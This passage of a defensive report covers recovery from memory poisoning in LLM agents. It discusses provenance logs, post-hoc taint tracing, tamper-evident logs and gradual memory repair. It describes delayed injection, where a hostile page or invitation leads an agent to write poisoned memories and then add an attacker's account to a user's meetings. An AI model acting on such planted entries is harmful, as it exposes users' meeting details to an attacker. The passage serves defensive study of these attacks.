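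Removing only the contaminated entries saves more of the memory but requires better records. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that log every write with the entry's source and version. An investigator could use such a log to trace the hostile page to each memory that came from it, and then to any summaries or skills based on those memories. One product, Zep Agent Skills, links each skill to the past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the skills that depend on it no longer appear in search until someone repairs them.

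When the log doesn't contain these links, an investigator can try to reconstruct them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyses a finished run to trace how information moved from its source to a tool call. On its developers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the tool reports, and a perfect score is 1. Because NeuroTaint works after the event, it can help investigators but can't stop the action they are investigating.

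A tamper-evident log uses cryptography to show whether anyone has altered an entry since the agent wrote it. In a delayed injection, the agent usually writes the hostile entry itself through the normal process, so the log would show no tampering. When Louck removed the log from the defence, neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed changed. The log still gives investigators a reliable record of when the entry appeared.

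*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) presents DREAM, a system meant to repair an agent's memory without finding every hostile entry. It gradually weakens suspicious memories and reinforces harmless ones. The developers report that this made agents significantly more robust against attacks such as MINJA. The approach could help when hostile and useful information are mixed, but DREAM still has to identify which memories are suspicious, and a false memory may look no different from a true one.

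*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that deleting a memory entry doesn't guarantee that its influence is gone. The agent may have passed the memory to other agents, whose owners would have to clean their own copies. Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't undo the actions the agent has already taken. In the calendar example, the user would also have to remove the attacker's account from every future meeting, and the attacker would still know whatever was in the invitations already sent.
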